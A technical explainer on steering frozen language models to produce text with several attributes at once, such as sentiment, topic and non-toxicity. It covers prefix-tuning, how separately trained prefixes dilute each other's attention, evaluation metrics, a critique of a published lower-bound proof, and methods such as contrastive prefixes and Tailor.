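# Controlling several attributes of a language model's text at once: prefixes, shared latent spaces, and interference between attributes

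## What it means to control several attributes at once

Controllable text generation means making a language model produce text with chosen properties, such as a positive tone or a given subject. Multi-aspect control is the harder task of giving one text several of these properties at once. Most methods leave a large pre-trained model unchanged and add a small trained component for each property. These components tend to work less well together than alone, and much of the research since 2022 has investigated why.

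### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens, meaning words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example: a model might put 44% on "all", 33% on "the" and 15% on "your". To write a text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text *x* of *n* tokens is therefore a product of many small predictions,

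$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the *i*-th. Every method of control has to shift these predictions somehow. A text comes out positive because, at one step after another, positive continuations had become more likely.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often between 12 and 96 of them. Weights are the numbers fixed by training, and activations are the vectors that the network computes in its layers as it processes a text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights.

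Attention is the step in each layer where information passes from one token to another. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the layer compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to and including *i*, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. Jurafsky and Martin write this as

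$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and softmax converts any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. A token's key determines how much weight the token gets, and its value determines what it contributes. Because the weights sum to one, a larger weight for one token leaves less for the others, which will matter when several added components compete for attention. A layer runs several such heads side by side and adds their combined output to the token's vector. It then adds the output of a small feedforward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a final softmax converts these scores into probabilities.

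### Aspects, attributes and control codes

An aspect is a dimension along which a text can vary, such as sentiment, topic or toxicity. An attribute is one value of an aspect. For example, "positive" is an attribute of sentiment, and "business" is an attribute of topic. A request for a positive, non-toxic text about business specifies one attribute for each of three aspects. "The bakery chain had its best year yet, and the staff have earned their bonus" would satisfy it.

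Some combinations are harder than others for reasons unrelated to technique, such as how often the attributes occur together in natural text. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, observe that business news is often bad news, about inflation for instance, so text that is both "positive" and "business" is less common. "Positive" and "non-toxic" usually go together, since text that praises people seldom insults them.

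An early approach was to train the whole model for control from the start. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained all 1.63 billion parameters of a model on text that began with control codes, which are short labels such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews". The model learned the probability of a text given its code, $p(x\mid c)$, where an ordinary model learns only $p(x)$. Training used 140 GB of text and took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU processors. The codes can be combined. "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 produces a very positive review, and the same code with a rating of 1.0 produces a very negative one. It surely helps that ratings and reviews appeared together in the training data. The researchers also tried new combinations, such as a politics forum's code with an opening in French, and got coherent text, but they show only one sample of each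 and give no success rates.

CTRL is limited to the codes it was trained with. When Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues compared their own method with CTRL in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), two of their seven topics, military and space, had no matching code. Adding a code requires training the large model further or retraining it.

The alternative that takes less compute is a control module, a small trained component that steers a model whose own weights stay fixed. It can act at four places. A prefix acts in attention, supplying extra keys and values ahead of the text's own. A low-rank update (LoRA) acts at the weights, adding to a weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, and only those two need training. A steering direction acts at the activations. It is a vector that brings out the attribute when added while the model is generating. The last kind of module acts at the output,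 raising the probabilities of tokens that suit the attribute just before the program draws one, without changing anything inside the network. How two modules interfere depends on where they act. Each prefix reduces the share of attention the other receives, whereas steering directions add together, which can help or hurt.

### One dataset per aspect

Ideally, the training data for the business example would be thousands of texts labeled as positive, non-toxic and about business, but very few texts have all three labels. Most labels come from where a text was published. A film review has a star rating and a news story has a section heading, but neither has both. Labeling everything by hand is impractical because the number of combinations multiplies with each added aspect. Two sentiments, four topics and two levels of toxicity make eight attributes but sixteen combinations. Adding past and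 present tense as a fourth aspect makes ten attributes and thirty-two combinations.

Most methods learn each aspect from a separate dataset. The usual three are IMDb film reviews for sentiment, AG News for topic (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and online comments from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge for toxicity. Gu and colleagues drew 10,000 sentences from each dataset, split evenly among its attributes, so they had 5,000 positive sentences and 2,500 about business.

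As a result, all the positive sentences are about films, and all the business sentences are news copy. A module that learns "positive" from IMDb may well also learn to mention actors and plots, which don't belong in a text about a bakery chain.

Some datasets do have labels for several attributes. *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used Yelp restaurant reviews labelled for both sentiment and cuisine, and software could extract each review's tense and keywords. With data like that, researchers can train modules on fully labelled text and see how far the ordinary procedure falls short.

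### Separate and joint training

In separate training, each control module learns from the data for one aspect, and the modules are combined only when the model generates text. In joint training, the modules learn together, so each can adapt to the others. Joint training does not strictly require text labelled for every aspect. Gu and colleagues, for instance, train one shared system on their three datasets and penalise it for keeping the aspects far apart.

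Separate and joint training differ most in how much training a new attribute requires. If one aspect takes an amount *C* of training, then separate modules for *N* old aspects and *M* new ones take (*N* + *M*)*C* in total, and the old modules don't need retraining. Joint training has to be repeated for the whole set. Huang and colleagues timed this by adding tense to systems that already controlled sentiment and topic. The jointly trained system of Gu and colleagues needed another 30.13 hours, while training one more separate prefix took 6.42 hours.

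The extra hours did improve results. With three aspects, the joint system reached 58.5% success on average, compared with 41.3% for the separate prefixes. But success doesn't rise with training time at a fixed rate. Huang and colleagues' own modules, trained separately but fitted with gates (learned factors that set how strongly a module acts), took 6.30 hours and reached 67.3%.

Attribute degeneration is the drop in success on one attribute when the system must also control others. Mutual interference is the difference between the model's internal states with separately trained modules and its internal states with jointly trained ones, and is thought to explain the drop.

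The business example shows that degeneration can affect one attribute much more than another. Gu and colleagues report that prefixes for a single attribute succeeded 93.5% of the time on "business" and 90.6% on "positive". They then used Contrastive Prefix, a method whose training already makes some allowance for the other aspects, to generate positive, non-toxic business texts. Success on "business" fell to 41.7%, while success on "positive" fell only to 87.4%. Success on "non-toxic" was 95.2%.

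### Measuring success

In most tests in this field, the system receives a short opening, such as "The chicken" or "In summary", and a combination of attributes, and has to continue the text. Gu and colleagues used 35 openings and eight combinations, with five continuations for each pairing of the two, for a total of 1,400 texts per system. That is a lot to grade by hand, so the grading is done by a classifier, a second model trained to label texts. **Classifier accuracy** on an aspect is the share of texts to which the classifier assigns the requested attribute.

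Such a score depends on the grader as well as the system. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) graded the same outputs with three sentiment classifiers. GeDi, a method that reweights output probabilities, scored 97.6% with one classifier and 81.0% with another. A gap of a few points between systems in different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one system is better.

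With several aspects there is also the matter of how to put the scores together. **Average success** is the mean of the accuracies on each aspect, counted separately, and most papers report this. **Joint success** is the share of texts that have all the requested attributes at once. The two can lie far apart. Take ten invented texts, all of them answers to the request for a positive, non-toxic text about business:

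| Text | Positive | Business | Non-toxic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Praise for a bakery chain's best year | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Warm report on new jobs at a shipyard | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Cheerful note on a start-up's first profit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. Glowing profile of a bank's new director | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. Rave review of a comedy | yes | no | yes | no |
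| 6. Delight at a cup final | yes | no | yes | no |
| 7. Fond memories of a seaside holiday | yes | no | yes | no |
| 8. Foul-mouthed attack on a company's board | no | yes | no | no |
| 9. Gloomy account of a flood | no | no | yes | no |
| 10. Complaint about a dull novel | no | no | yes | no |
| **Success** | **70%** | **50%** | **90%** | **40%** |

Average success is (70 + 50 + 90) / 3 = 70%, yet only 40% of the texts have all three attributes the user wanted. The three separate rates don't determine this joint rate, which also depends on how often failures fall on the same texts. With these rates, it could be anywhere from 10%, if no text failed on more than one attribute, to 50%, the lowest of the three.

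The same arithmetic applies to the Contrastive Prefix result. If 41.7% of its texts were about business, at most 41.7% can have met the whole request, even though its three figures average 74.8%.

Lorandi and Belz object to the average for this reason, and count a text as a success only if both its sentiment and its topic are right. One prefix-based system in their test had an average success of 75.2% and a joint success of 53.9%. With two sentiments and four topics requested equally often, a system that ignored the request would have an expected average success of 37.5% and an expected joint success of 12.5%.

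A system could also meet every request with ungrammatical or endlessly repeated text, so papers report two further measures. **Perplexity** stands in for fluency. A separate language model *M* computes the probability of the finished text *S*, and

$$\mathrm{PPL}(S)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|S|}\ln p_M(S)\right),$$

where |*S*| is the number of tokens. If *M* gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Lower is better, on the assumption that fluent text is predictable text. That assumption is shaky, because good but unusual writing also gets a high perplexity. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, GeDi had a perplexity of 116.6 and the two variants of Contrastive Prefix had 54.6 and 31.9. Human graders nonetheless found GeDi the more fluent, with 3.08 points out of 5 against 2.26.

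**Distinctness** measures diversity as the number of different words, or of different runs of two or three words, divided by the total number. "The firm grew and the firm grew" has four different words out of seven, or 57%. Gu and colleagues average the figures for single words, pairs and triples over texts with different openings, which shows when a system produces much the same text whatever the opening. Random words from a dictionary would score close to 100%, so high distinctness is desirable only when the text is also fluent.

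## How a prefix steers a model, and why two prefixes weaken each other

Prefix-tuning grew out of prompting. An instruction placed before a text affects what a model writes because later tokens attend to the instruction's keys and values. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) replaces the instruction with a prefix of trained keys and values that don't correspond to any word. The model attends to these just as it attends to the keys and values of real tokens.

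### Training a prefix

Every attention layer has its own set of prefix keys and values, and training changes no other numbers. With a prefix in place, a layer computes

$$H=\mathrm{Att}(Q,\,[P_K;K],\,[P_V;V]).$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the text, and $P_K$ and $P_V$ are the keys and values of the prefix. Square brackets denote concatenation. Text tokens draw information from the prefix, but the prefix has no queries, so it draws none from the text or from a second prefix beside it.

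To train a "positive" prefix, a program puts the prefix in front of a positive review, runs the fixed model on both, and records the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. It then computes how a small change in each number of the prefix would affect those probabilities, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that raises them. Repeating this over thousands of reviews produces a prefix that makes positive reviews more likely.

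Li and Liang found that training was unstable when they adjusted the prefix directly, so they trained a smaller matrix together with a feedforward network that expands it into the prefix. After training, they saved the prefix and discarded the network.

With GPT-2, training a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model worked about as well as full fine-tuning for turning data tables into sentences. With BART, a prefix of the same relative size did somewhat worse than full fine-tuning at summarizing news, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary.

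Prompt-tuning is a simpler, related method. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained vectors only at the model's input, where the word embeddings go. The layers above compute keys and values for these vectors as they do for words. This leaves far fewer numbers to train, but as a result small models perform worse than with full fine-tuning. The gap closed only once models had billions of parameters.

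### A head's output as a weighted average

The effect of a prefix on one attention head has a simple exact form, which He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived. Fix one query $q$, and call $m_j=\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$ the attention mass of key $j$. This is the quantity that softmax divides by the total to get a weight. Let $M_T$ be the sum of the masses over the text and $M_P$ the sum over the prefix. The head's output is then

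$$\frac{\sum_{j\in T}m_jv_j+\sum_{j\in P}m_jv_j}{M_T+M_P}.$$

Without the prefix, the output would have been $\bar h=\sum_{j\in T}m_jv_j/M_T$. If the query could attend only to the prefix, the output would be $\Delta h=\sum_{j\in P}m_jv_j/M_P$. Substituting both gives

$$h=(1-\lambda)\,\bar h+\lambda\,\Delta h,\qquad \lambda=\frac{M_P}{M_T+M_P}.$$

The new output is a weighted average of the ordinary output and an offset determined by the prefix. The weight $\lambda$ depends on the query, so the same prefix can act strongly at one token and hardly at all at the next.

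$\lambda$ is never zero, because an exponential is always positive, so even a prefix of all zeros receives some attention and changes the output. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, class prefix-tuning as a method that does not start from the original model, whereas a low-rank update can start at zero and leave the model unchanged.

### What a prefix can and cannot change

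Within a single layer, a prefix multiplies the attention weight of every text token by the same factor, $1-\lambda$. If a token attended twice as much to "bakery" as to "year" without a prefix, it still does with any prefix. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix of one vector can only push the head's output toward one fixed point. A longer prefix can push it in more directions, at most one per vector, but the prefixes they examined used few of them because attention was split among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way for every input.

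They tested this limit on very small transformers. One model, with a single layer and a single head, had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached 0%, because descending order requires the head to attend to the large digits first, and the prefix couldn't make it do so.

Another model had been trained on four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one, and adding two) but couldn't tell which one was wanted, so it was right about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. With a prefix, a 40-layer model trained the same way could also sort and then add one, a new combination, with 93% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 1% on counting repeated digits, which none of the four tasks had involved.

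On this account, a prefix selects among things the model can already do. That mostly suits attribute control, because a large model's pre-training data includes plenty of cheerful and business text, and the prefix only has to steer the model toward one kind.

Researchers disagree about how far these limits apply to deep models. Petrov and colleagues themselves show that a prefix in one layer can change the attention pattern in the next. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that prefix-tuning greatly changed the attention patterns of deep language models, even though it performed badly on them. They conclude that an inability to alter attention can't explain the bad performance.

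By contrast, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reviews a proof that a suitable pre-trained transformer can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, given the right prefix. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that even a one-layer attention network with random weights can be steered to approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. They explicitly construct the kind of input vectors that are normally trained, and greater accuracy requires longer prompts and larger vectors.

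These results are compatible with the sorting failure because they show only that a suitable prefix exists for some networks, not that training will find one of ordinary length for a given model. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some target tasks can be achieved only by changing the weights.

### Two prefixes in one head

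The plainest way to combine two prefixes is to put one after the other. Their keys then share a single softmax with the text, and the weighted average gains a third term:

$$h_{AB}=\gamma\,\bar h+\alpha\,\Delta h_A+\beta\,\Delta h_B,\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1.$$

For one query in one attention head, the text might have an attention mass of 2, prefix A ("positive") a mass of 6, and prefix B ("business") a mass of 2. Each one's weight is its mass divided by the total.

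| In the softmax | Total mass | Weight of text | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and A | 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | – |
| Text and B | 4 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Text, A and B | 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Prefix A's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.60, a loss of one fifth, and prefix B's falls from 0.50 to 0.20, a loss of three fifths. Adding a second prefix multiplies the weight of the first by one minus the share that the second receives, which gives $0.75\times(1-0.2)=0.6$ for A and $0.5\times(1-0.6)=0.2$ for B, so the prefix with the smaller mass always loses the larger fraction.

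Besides reducing each other's weight, two prefixes can have offsets that point in opposing directions. Suppose that B's offset moves the output by 1 in a direction that makes business text more likely. The "positive" prefix was trained on film reviews, so its offset might well move the output by −0.5 in that same direction. Alone, B contributes $0.5\times 1=0.5$. With both prefixes present, the total is $0.2\times1-0.6\times0.5=-0.1$, so together they make business text slightly less likely.

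A prefix trained separately can acquire a mass large enough to crowd out another prefix, because no other prefix is present during training and nothing in the objective discourages it. A related case shows how little such a prefix adapts to situations missing from its training. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) studied prefixes that stand in for a long document, trained on questions about that document. When the user asked about something unrelated, the trained prefix disturbed the model's answer more than the full document did. A model can largely ignore the keys of an irrelevant text, but it was less able to ignore the trained keys, which had never been trained on unrelated questions.

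The dilution also depends on the text's length. If the text's mass in the example grows from 2 to 20 as the model writes, B has a weight of 0.09 alone and 0.07 beside A. Adding A now does little harm, but both prefixes are weak anyway. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of single prefixes on modern models to this trade-off, in which a long prefix leaves little weight for the input and vice versa.

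To support this, they moved the prefix out of the softmax and added its contribution to the head's output, so that it no longer reduces the weight of the text. Average performance over six few-shot settings was 29.4 points higher than with ordinary prefix-tuning. But they also replaced the prefix with a more flexible trained matrix, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from moving the prefix out of the softmax.

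### Why later layers break the arithmetic

The masses of 2, 6 and 2 hold for one head, one query and one layer. The second layer computes its queries, keys and values from the first layer's output, so the queries that attend to each prefix differ from those in its training.

Petrov and colleagues work this out for one prefix in a simplified network with nothing between two attention layers, and the same calculation extends to two. Let $t_i$ be the ordinary first-layer output at token $i$, and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the offsets of two single-vector prefixes, with weights $a_i$ and $b_i$. The output becomes

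$$t_i'=(1-a_i-b_i)\,t_i+a_i\,\mu_A+b_i\,\mu_B .$$

In the second layer, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $t_i'^{\top}Wt_j'$, where the fixed matrix $W$ combines the query and key weights. Multiplying this out produces nine terms, among them

$$a_i b_j\,\mu_A^{\top}W\mu_B+b_i a_j\,\mu_B^{\top}W\mu_A .$$

These two terms contain both prefixes. During separate training, either $a$ or $b$ was zero, so both terms were zero and the training loss could not reflect any harm they might cause when the prefixes are combined.

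A small change in a score can have a large effect because the mass is exponential in the score. Suppose B's offset in the first layer raises the score between the query and A's second-layer keys by 1. A's mass rises from 6 to about 16, and B's weight in that layer falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Lowering the score would instead increase B's weight. After a dozen layers, you can no longer predict from the first layer's weights which prefix will have the stronger effect, so you generally have to measure it.

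### Measuring the interference

Huang and colleagues put a number on mutual interference. Write $\hat\phi_1,\hat\phi_2$ for two separately trained prefixes, $\tilde\phi_1,\tilde\phi_2$ for a pair trained together on texts with both labels, and $H(x,\cdot,\cdot)$ for a layer's output on input $x$. Mutual interference is approximately

$$\mathrm{MI}\approx\bigl\lVert H(x,\hat\phi_1,\hat\phi_2)-H(x,\tilde\phi_1,\tilde\phi_2)\bigr\rVert ,$$

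the length of the difference between the two outputs. A larger distance is taken to mean that the separate prefixes fit together worse.

They averaged this distance over Yelp reviews and plotted it across 12 layers. Under prefix-tuning, which inserts vectors into every layer, the distance grew with depth. Prompt-tuning, which inserts vectors only at the bottom, had less interference and lost less control. Across the three methods they compared, a larger distance at the twelfth layer went with a greater loss of control.

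That is suggestive, but it rests on only three methods. Some of the measured distance may also be harmless, because two jointly trained pairs that started from different random numbers could produce different internal states and still control the text equally well. Comparing two such pairs would show how much of the distance is harmless.

### The lower bound, line by line

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof, for a single attention head, that interference can't be avoided. They conclude that it always exceeds a positive amount that grows with the size of the prefixes.

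With prefix A alone, the head's output is $h_A=s_A\bar h+t_A\Delta h_A$, where $s_A+t_A=1$, and likewise for B. With both, it is $h_{AB}$ as above. In the worked example, $t_A=0.75$ and $t_B=0.5$, while $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=\gamma=0.2$. Let $\tilde h$ be the output under the jointly trained pair. The proof opens with the triangle inequality:

$$\lVert\tilde h-h_{AB}\rVert\;\ge\;\lVert\tilde h-\gamma\bar h\rVert-\lVert\alpha\Delta h_A+\beta\Delta h_B\rVert .$$

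This is sound. Next comes an assumption, that the jointly trained pair moves the output further than the two separate prefixes do in total:

$$\lVert\tilde h-\bar h\rVert\;>\;\lVert h_A-\bar h\rVert+\lVert h_B-\bar h\rVert .$$

The reason given is that two prefixes acting together interact, which ought to make their effect larger. Nothing proves it, and joint training might equally well lead to smaller changes that fit together better. From this assumption the proof passes to

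$$\lVert\tilde h-h_{AB}\rVert\;>\;\lVert h_A-\gamma\bar h\rVert+\lVert h_B-\gamma\bar h\rVert-\lVert\alpha\Delta h_A+\beta\Delta h_B\rVert .$$

But the assumption was about distances from $\bar h$, and this line needs the same statement about distances from $\gamma\bar h$, which doesn't follow. The proof then replaces $\gamma$ with the larger number $s_A$ in the term for A, and with $s_B$ in the term for B. Since $h_A-s_A\bar h=t_A\Delta h_A$, this would leave the simple expressions $t_A\lVert\Delta h_A\rVert$ and $t_B\lVert\Delta h_B\rVert$. A second use of the triangle inequality gives the result:

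$$\mathrm{MI}\;>\;(t_A-\alpha)\lVert\Delta h_A\rVert+(t_B-\beta)\lVert\Delta h_B\rVert .$$

The coefficients are the weights that each prefix loses to dilution, 0.15 for A and 0.30 for B in the example.

Replacing $\gamma$ is valid only if it makes the terms no larger, and this condition can fail when an offset points in the opposite direction to the ordinary output. Suppose the outputs are single numbers, with $\bar h=1$ and $\Delta h_B=-1$. Then $h_B=0.5-0.5=0$, and its distance from $\gamma\bar h$ is 0.2. The proof replaces this distance with $t_B\lVert\Delta h_B\rVert=0.5$, which is too large for a lower bound.

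The bound can be false even when the assumption holds. With the weights of the example, $\bar h=1$ and both offsets equal to 1.2, we get $h_A=1.15$, $h_B=1.10$ and $h_{AB}=1.16$. If the jointly trained pair gives $\tilde h=1.3$, the assumption holds, since 0.30 is more than 0.15 + 0.10. The interference is then $1.3-1.16=0.14$, but under the bound it should exceed $0.15\times1.2+0.30\times1.2=0.54$.

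A small change repairs the argument. If each offset is measured from the ordinary output, then $h_A-\bar h=t_A(\Delta h_A-\bar h)$ and $h_{AB}-\bar h=\alpha(\Delta h_A-\bar h)+\beta(\Delta h_B-\bar h)$, because the weights add up to one. The assumption and the triangle inequality then give

$$\mathrm{MI}\;>\;(t_A-\alpha)\lVert\Delta h_A-\bar h\rVert+(t_B-\beta)\lVert\Delta h_B-\bar h\rVert$$

with no replacement of $\gamma$ at all. For the numbers above this is 0.09, safely below 0.14.

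The repaired bound still depends on the assumption, and some assumption is unavoidable because two separately trained prefixes could happen to work perfectly together. Joint training could then leave them unchanged, and the interference would be zero. So the proof doesn't establish the "irreparable gap" that Huang and colleagues infer between separately and jointly trained prefixes.

The lower bound motivates the paper's own method, Prompt Gating, which limits the size of each module's contribution. But the argument is loose, because reducing a lower bound doesn't force the quantity it bounds to fall. The case for smaller contributions therefore has to come from experiments.

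### How much control is lost

Huang and colleagues trained separate prefixes for BART-large on Yelp reviews, with two sentiments and three cuisines, and then joined one of each. The model continued 15 neutral openings 25 times for each of the six combinations. Average success was 58.3%, down 23.3 points from the same prefixes used one at a time. Perplexity rose from about 22 to 147, so the texts became much less fluent as well. The loss was very uneven:

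| Requested attribute | Success with one prefix | Success with two |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70.7% | 61.0% |
| Negative | 98.9% | 34.1% |
| Asian | 77.9% | 65.5% |
| American | 84.0% | 79.1% |
| Mexican | 73.6% | 62.8% |

The classifier, which chooses between positive and negative, labeled about 66% of the reviews positive when the researchers requested negative ones, and 61% positive when they requested positive ones. The sentiment prefix had stopped controlling sentiment, while the cuisine prefix still worked most of the time (a system that ignored the requested cuisine would get a third right).

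We would expect this pattern if cuisine prefixes tended to have the larger attention masses. But the experiment didn't measure the masses, and opposed offsets or effects in later layers could produce the same pattern.

Adding more prefixes weakened control further. With tense as a third aspect, success was 44.9% on sentiment, 54.4% on topic and 24.5% on tense. When the researchers added required keywords as a fourth, the rates fell to 37.3%, 32.5% and 18.8%, which left topic control at the level of guessing.

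Prompt-tuning lost only 7.3 points on average in the two-aspect test, but it had little room to fall because its success on sentiment was 54.1%, close to chance, even with a single module.

A test on German-to-English translation gives a fairer comparison, because prompt-tuning worked well alone there. The controlled attributes were the keywords that appeared in the translation and its tense. Joining separately trained modules lowered prompt-tuning's average success by 5.2 points and its BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 1.2 points. For prefix-tuning, average success fell by 58.8 points to 25.5%, and BLEU fell from 36.7 to 0.4, which is too low for the output to be a useful translation. Inserting vectors at every layer does seem to make separately trained modules much harder to combine.

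BART-large is small by current standards, and the closest evidence from newer and larger models concerns documents instead of attributes. *Cartridges* (2025) introduced a way to compress a document into a trained prefix, called a cartridge, that the model can use to answer questions. Several cartridges can be joined, as attribute prefixes can, but researchers disagree about how well this works.

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with multiple-choice questions about patient records. Accuracy was 60% with the right cartridge alone. Joining two cartridges lowered it by 3.75 points, which was within the noise. Joining four lowered it by 16.9 points, and joining eight lowered it by 26.3.

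About half of the loss with eight cartridges came from repeated copies of the marker that opens a text. Each cartridge began with its own copy, but this marker normally appears exactly once in a model's input and tends to receive a great deal of attention. Shepard recovered 13.75 of the 26.3 lost points by removing the seven extra copies. Removing an ordinary vector made no difference. Anyone joining prefixes that contain such a marker can make the same repair simply by removing the extra copies. It does not apply to Li and Liang's prefixes, which consist only of trained vectors.

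Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, found a steeper drop on Qwen3-8B. With separately trained cartridges, the model scored 73.6% when given only the right one and 26.0% when given all 20, which was below the 37.5% it scored with no cartridge. They left any special tokens in place when joining the cartridges, and duplicated markers may explain some of the drop.

Cartridges trained with others present did far better, scoring 79.0% when only the right one was loaded and 77.8% when all 20 were. Twenty prefixes shared the softmax with hardly any loss, so its capacity can't have been the obstacle. The earlier cartridges did worse because they had been trained without other prefixes present. Attribute control is harder in one respect, because the model can ignore the other 19 cartridges when it answers a question about one patient, but it needs both prefixes to act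 at once when it writes a positive text about business.

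## Training and joining prefixes so that they interfere less

Since few texts are labelled for two aspects, four methods from 2022 and 2023 use data labelled for one aspect at a time. A more recent method has a larger model write texts labelled for both.

### Training opposing attributes against each other

An ordinary "positive" prefix trains only on positive reviews. Much of what it picks up, such as a tendency to mention actors, would suit a negative review just as well. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, therefore train all the prefixes of an aspect at once. For a text $x$ with attribute $y$, the loss is

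$$\mathcal L=\omega_1\mathcal L_{LM}+\omega_2\mathcal L_d,\qquad \mathcal L_{LM}=-\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},y),\qquad \mathcal L_d=-\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')}.$$

$\mathcal L_{LM}$ is the usual prefix-tuning loss, and $\mathcal L_d$ is the contrastive loss. The sum in the denominator runs over every attribute of the aspect, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If a positive review is four times as probable under the "positive" prefix as under the "negative" one, $\mathcal L_d$ is $-\ln(4/5)$, or about 0.22. If it's equally probable under both, $\mathcal L_d$ is about 0.69. Mentioning actors makes a film review more probable under both prefixes but doesn't change the ratio, so it lowers $\mathcal L_{LM}$ but not $\mathcal L_d$.

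On GPT-2 medium, with one attribute at a time, the contrast raised success on "negative" from 65.1% to 79.9% and on "positive" from 75.5% to 83.3%. It helped most when there were many attributes to confuse, raising success from 56.5% to 90.3% on the 14 topics of DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries. It also reduced toxic continuations from 51.7% to 21.7%. Avoiding toxicity depends mostly on learning what not to write, which ordinary prefix training doesn't teach.

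None of this makes a sentiment prefix compatible with a topic prefix, because the contrast is only within an aspect. Qian and colleagues tried two ways of controlling both. One was to train each aspect's prefixes separately and concatenate them. The other, which they call semi-supervised, treats every text as partly labelled. An Amazon product review has a sentiment label but no topic, so an encoder (a second GPT-2 with one added layer) guesses the topic. It turns the text into a vector and favours whichever topic prefix lies closest:

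$$q(z\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(-\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(x)-H_z\rVert\bigr),$$

where $H_z$ is the prefix for attribute $z$. The prefixes for the known sentiment and the guessed topic then train together on that review. A further loss term trains the encoder on the labels that do exist. For the first 80,000 steps only the encoder learns, and the prefixes join in for another 80,000.

| Method | Requested sentiment | Success on sentiment | Success on topic | Perplexity |
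|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Negative | 66.0% | 64.9% | 18.2 |
| Concatenation | Positive | 81.8% | 71.2% | 16.8 |
| Semi-supervised | Negative | 81.2% | 76.9% | 41.3 |
| Semi-supervised | Positive | 88.9% | 73.1% | 38.5 |
| Semi-supervised, no contrast | Negative | 61.0% | 38.1% | 33.8 |
| Semi-supervised, no contrast | Positive | 81.0% | 45.3% | 28.1 |

Semi-supervised training improved control, most of all for negative texts, but it more than doubled perplexity. Qian and colleagues say this does not sacrifice too much linguistic quality, which seems to understate the loss. Having both prefixes present in training also isn't enough without the contrast. Versions trained without it had far lower topic success than plain concatenation of contrastive prefixes, so the contrast within each aspect contributed more than the guessed labels did.

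### Keeping each prompt as it was in training

*Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses prompt-tuning with GPT-2, training 128 vectors for each attribute. Unlike Li and Liang's prefixes, these vectors have their own queries, which creates an extra problem when two prompts are placed side by side.

During training, the "Mexican food" prompt comes first in the input, so its vectors attend only to one another. Placing it after a "positive" prompt changes it from the version that worked in training. Its vectors now attend to the "positive" vectors as well, which changes their keys and values in every layer above the first. They also occupy positions 129 to 256 instead of 1 to 128, and GPT-2 adds a different vector to its input at each position.

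Two changes at generation time undo this, with no further training. An attention mask adds a matrix $M$ to the scores before the softmax:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}+M\right),\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & i\text{ in the second prompt, } j\text{ in the first}\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Since the exponential of $-\infty$ is zero, the second prompt gives no attention weight to the first. The other change is to number the positions in each prompt from 1 to 128 and start the text at 129, as if there were only one prompt. With both changes, each prompt's keys and values in every layer are the same as in training. But the text still attends to both prompts within one softmax, so attention to one still reduces attention to the other.

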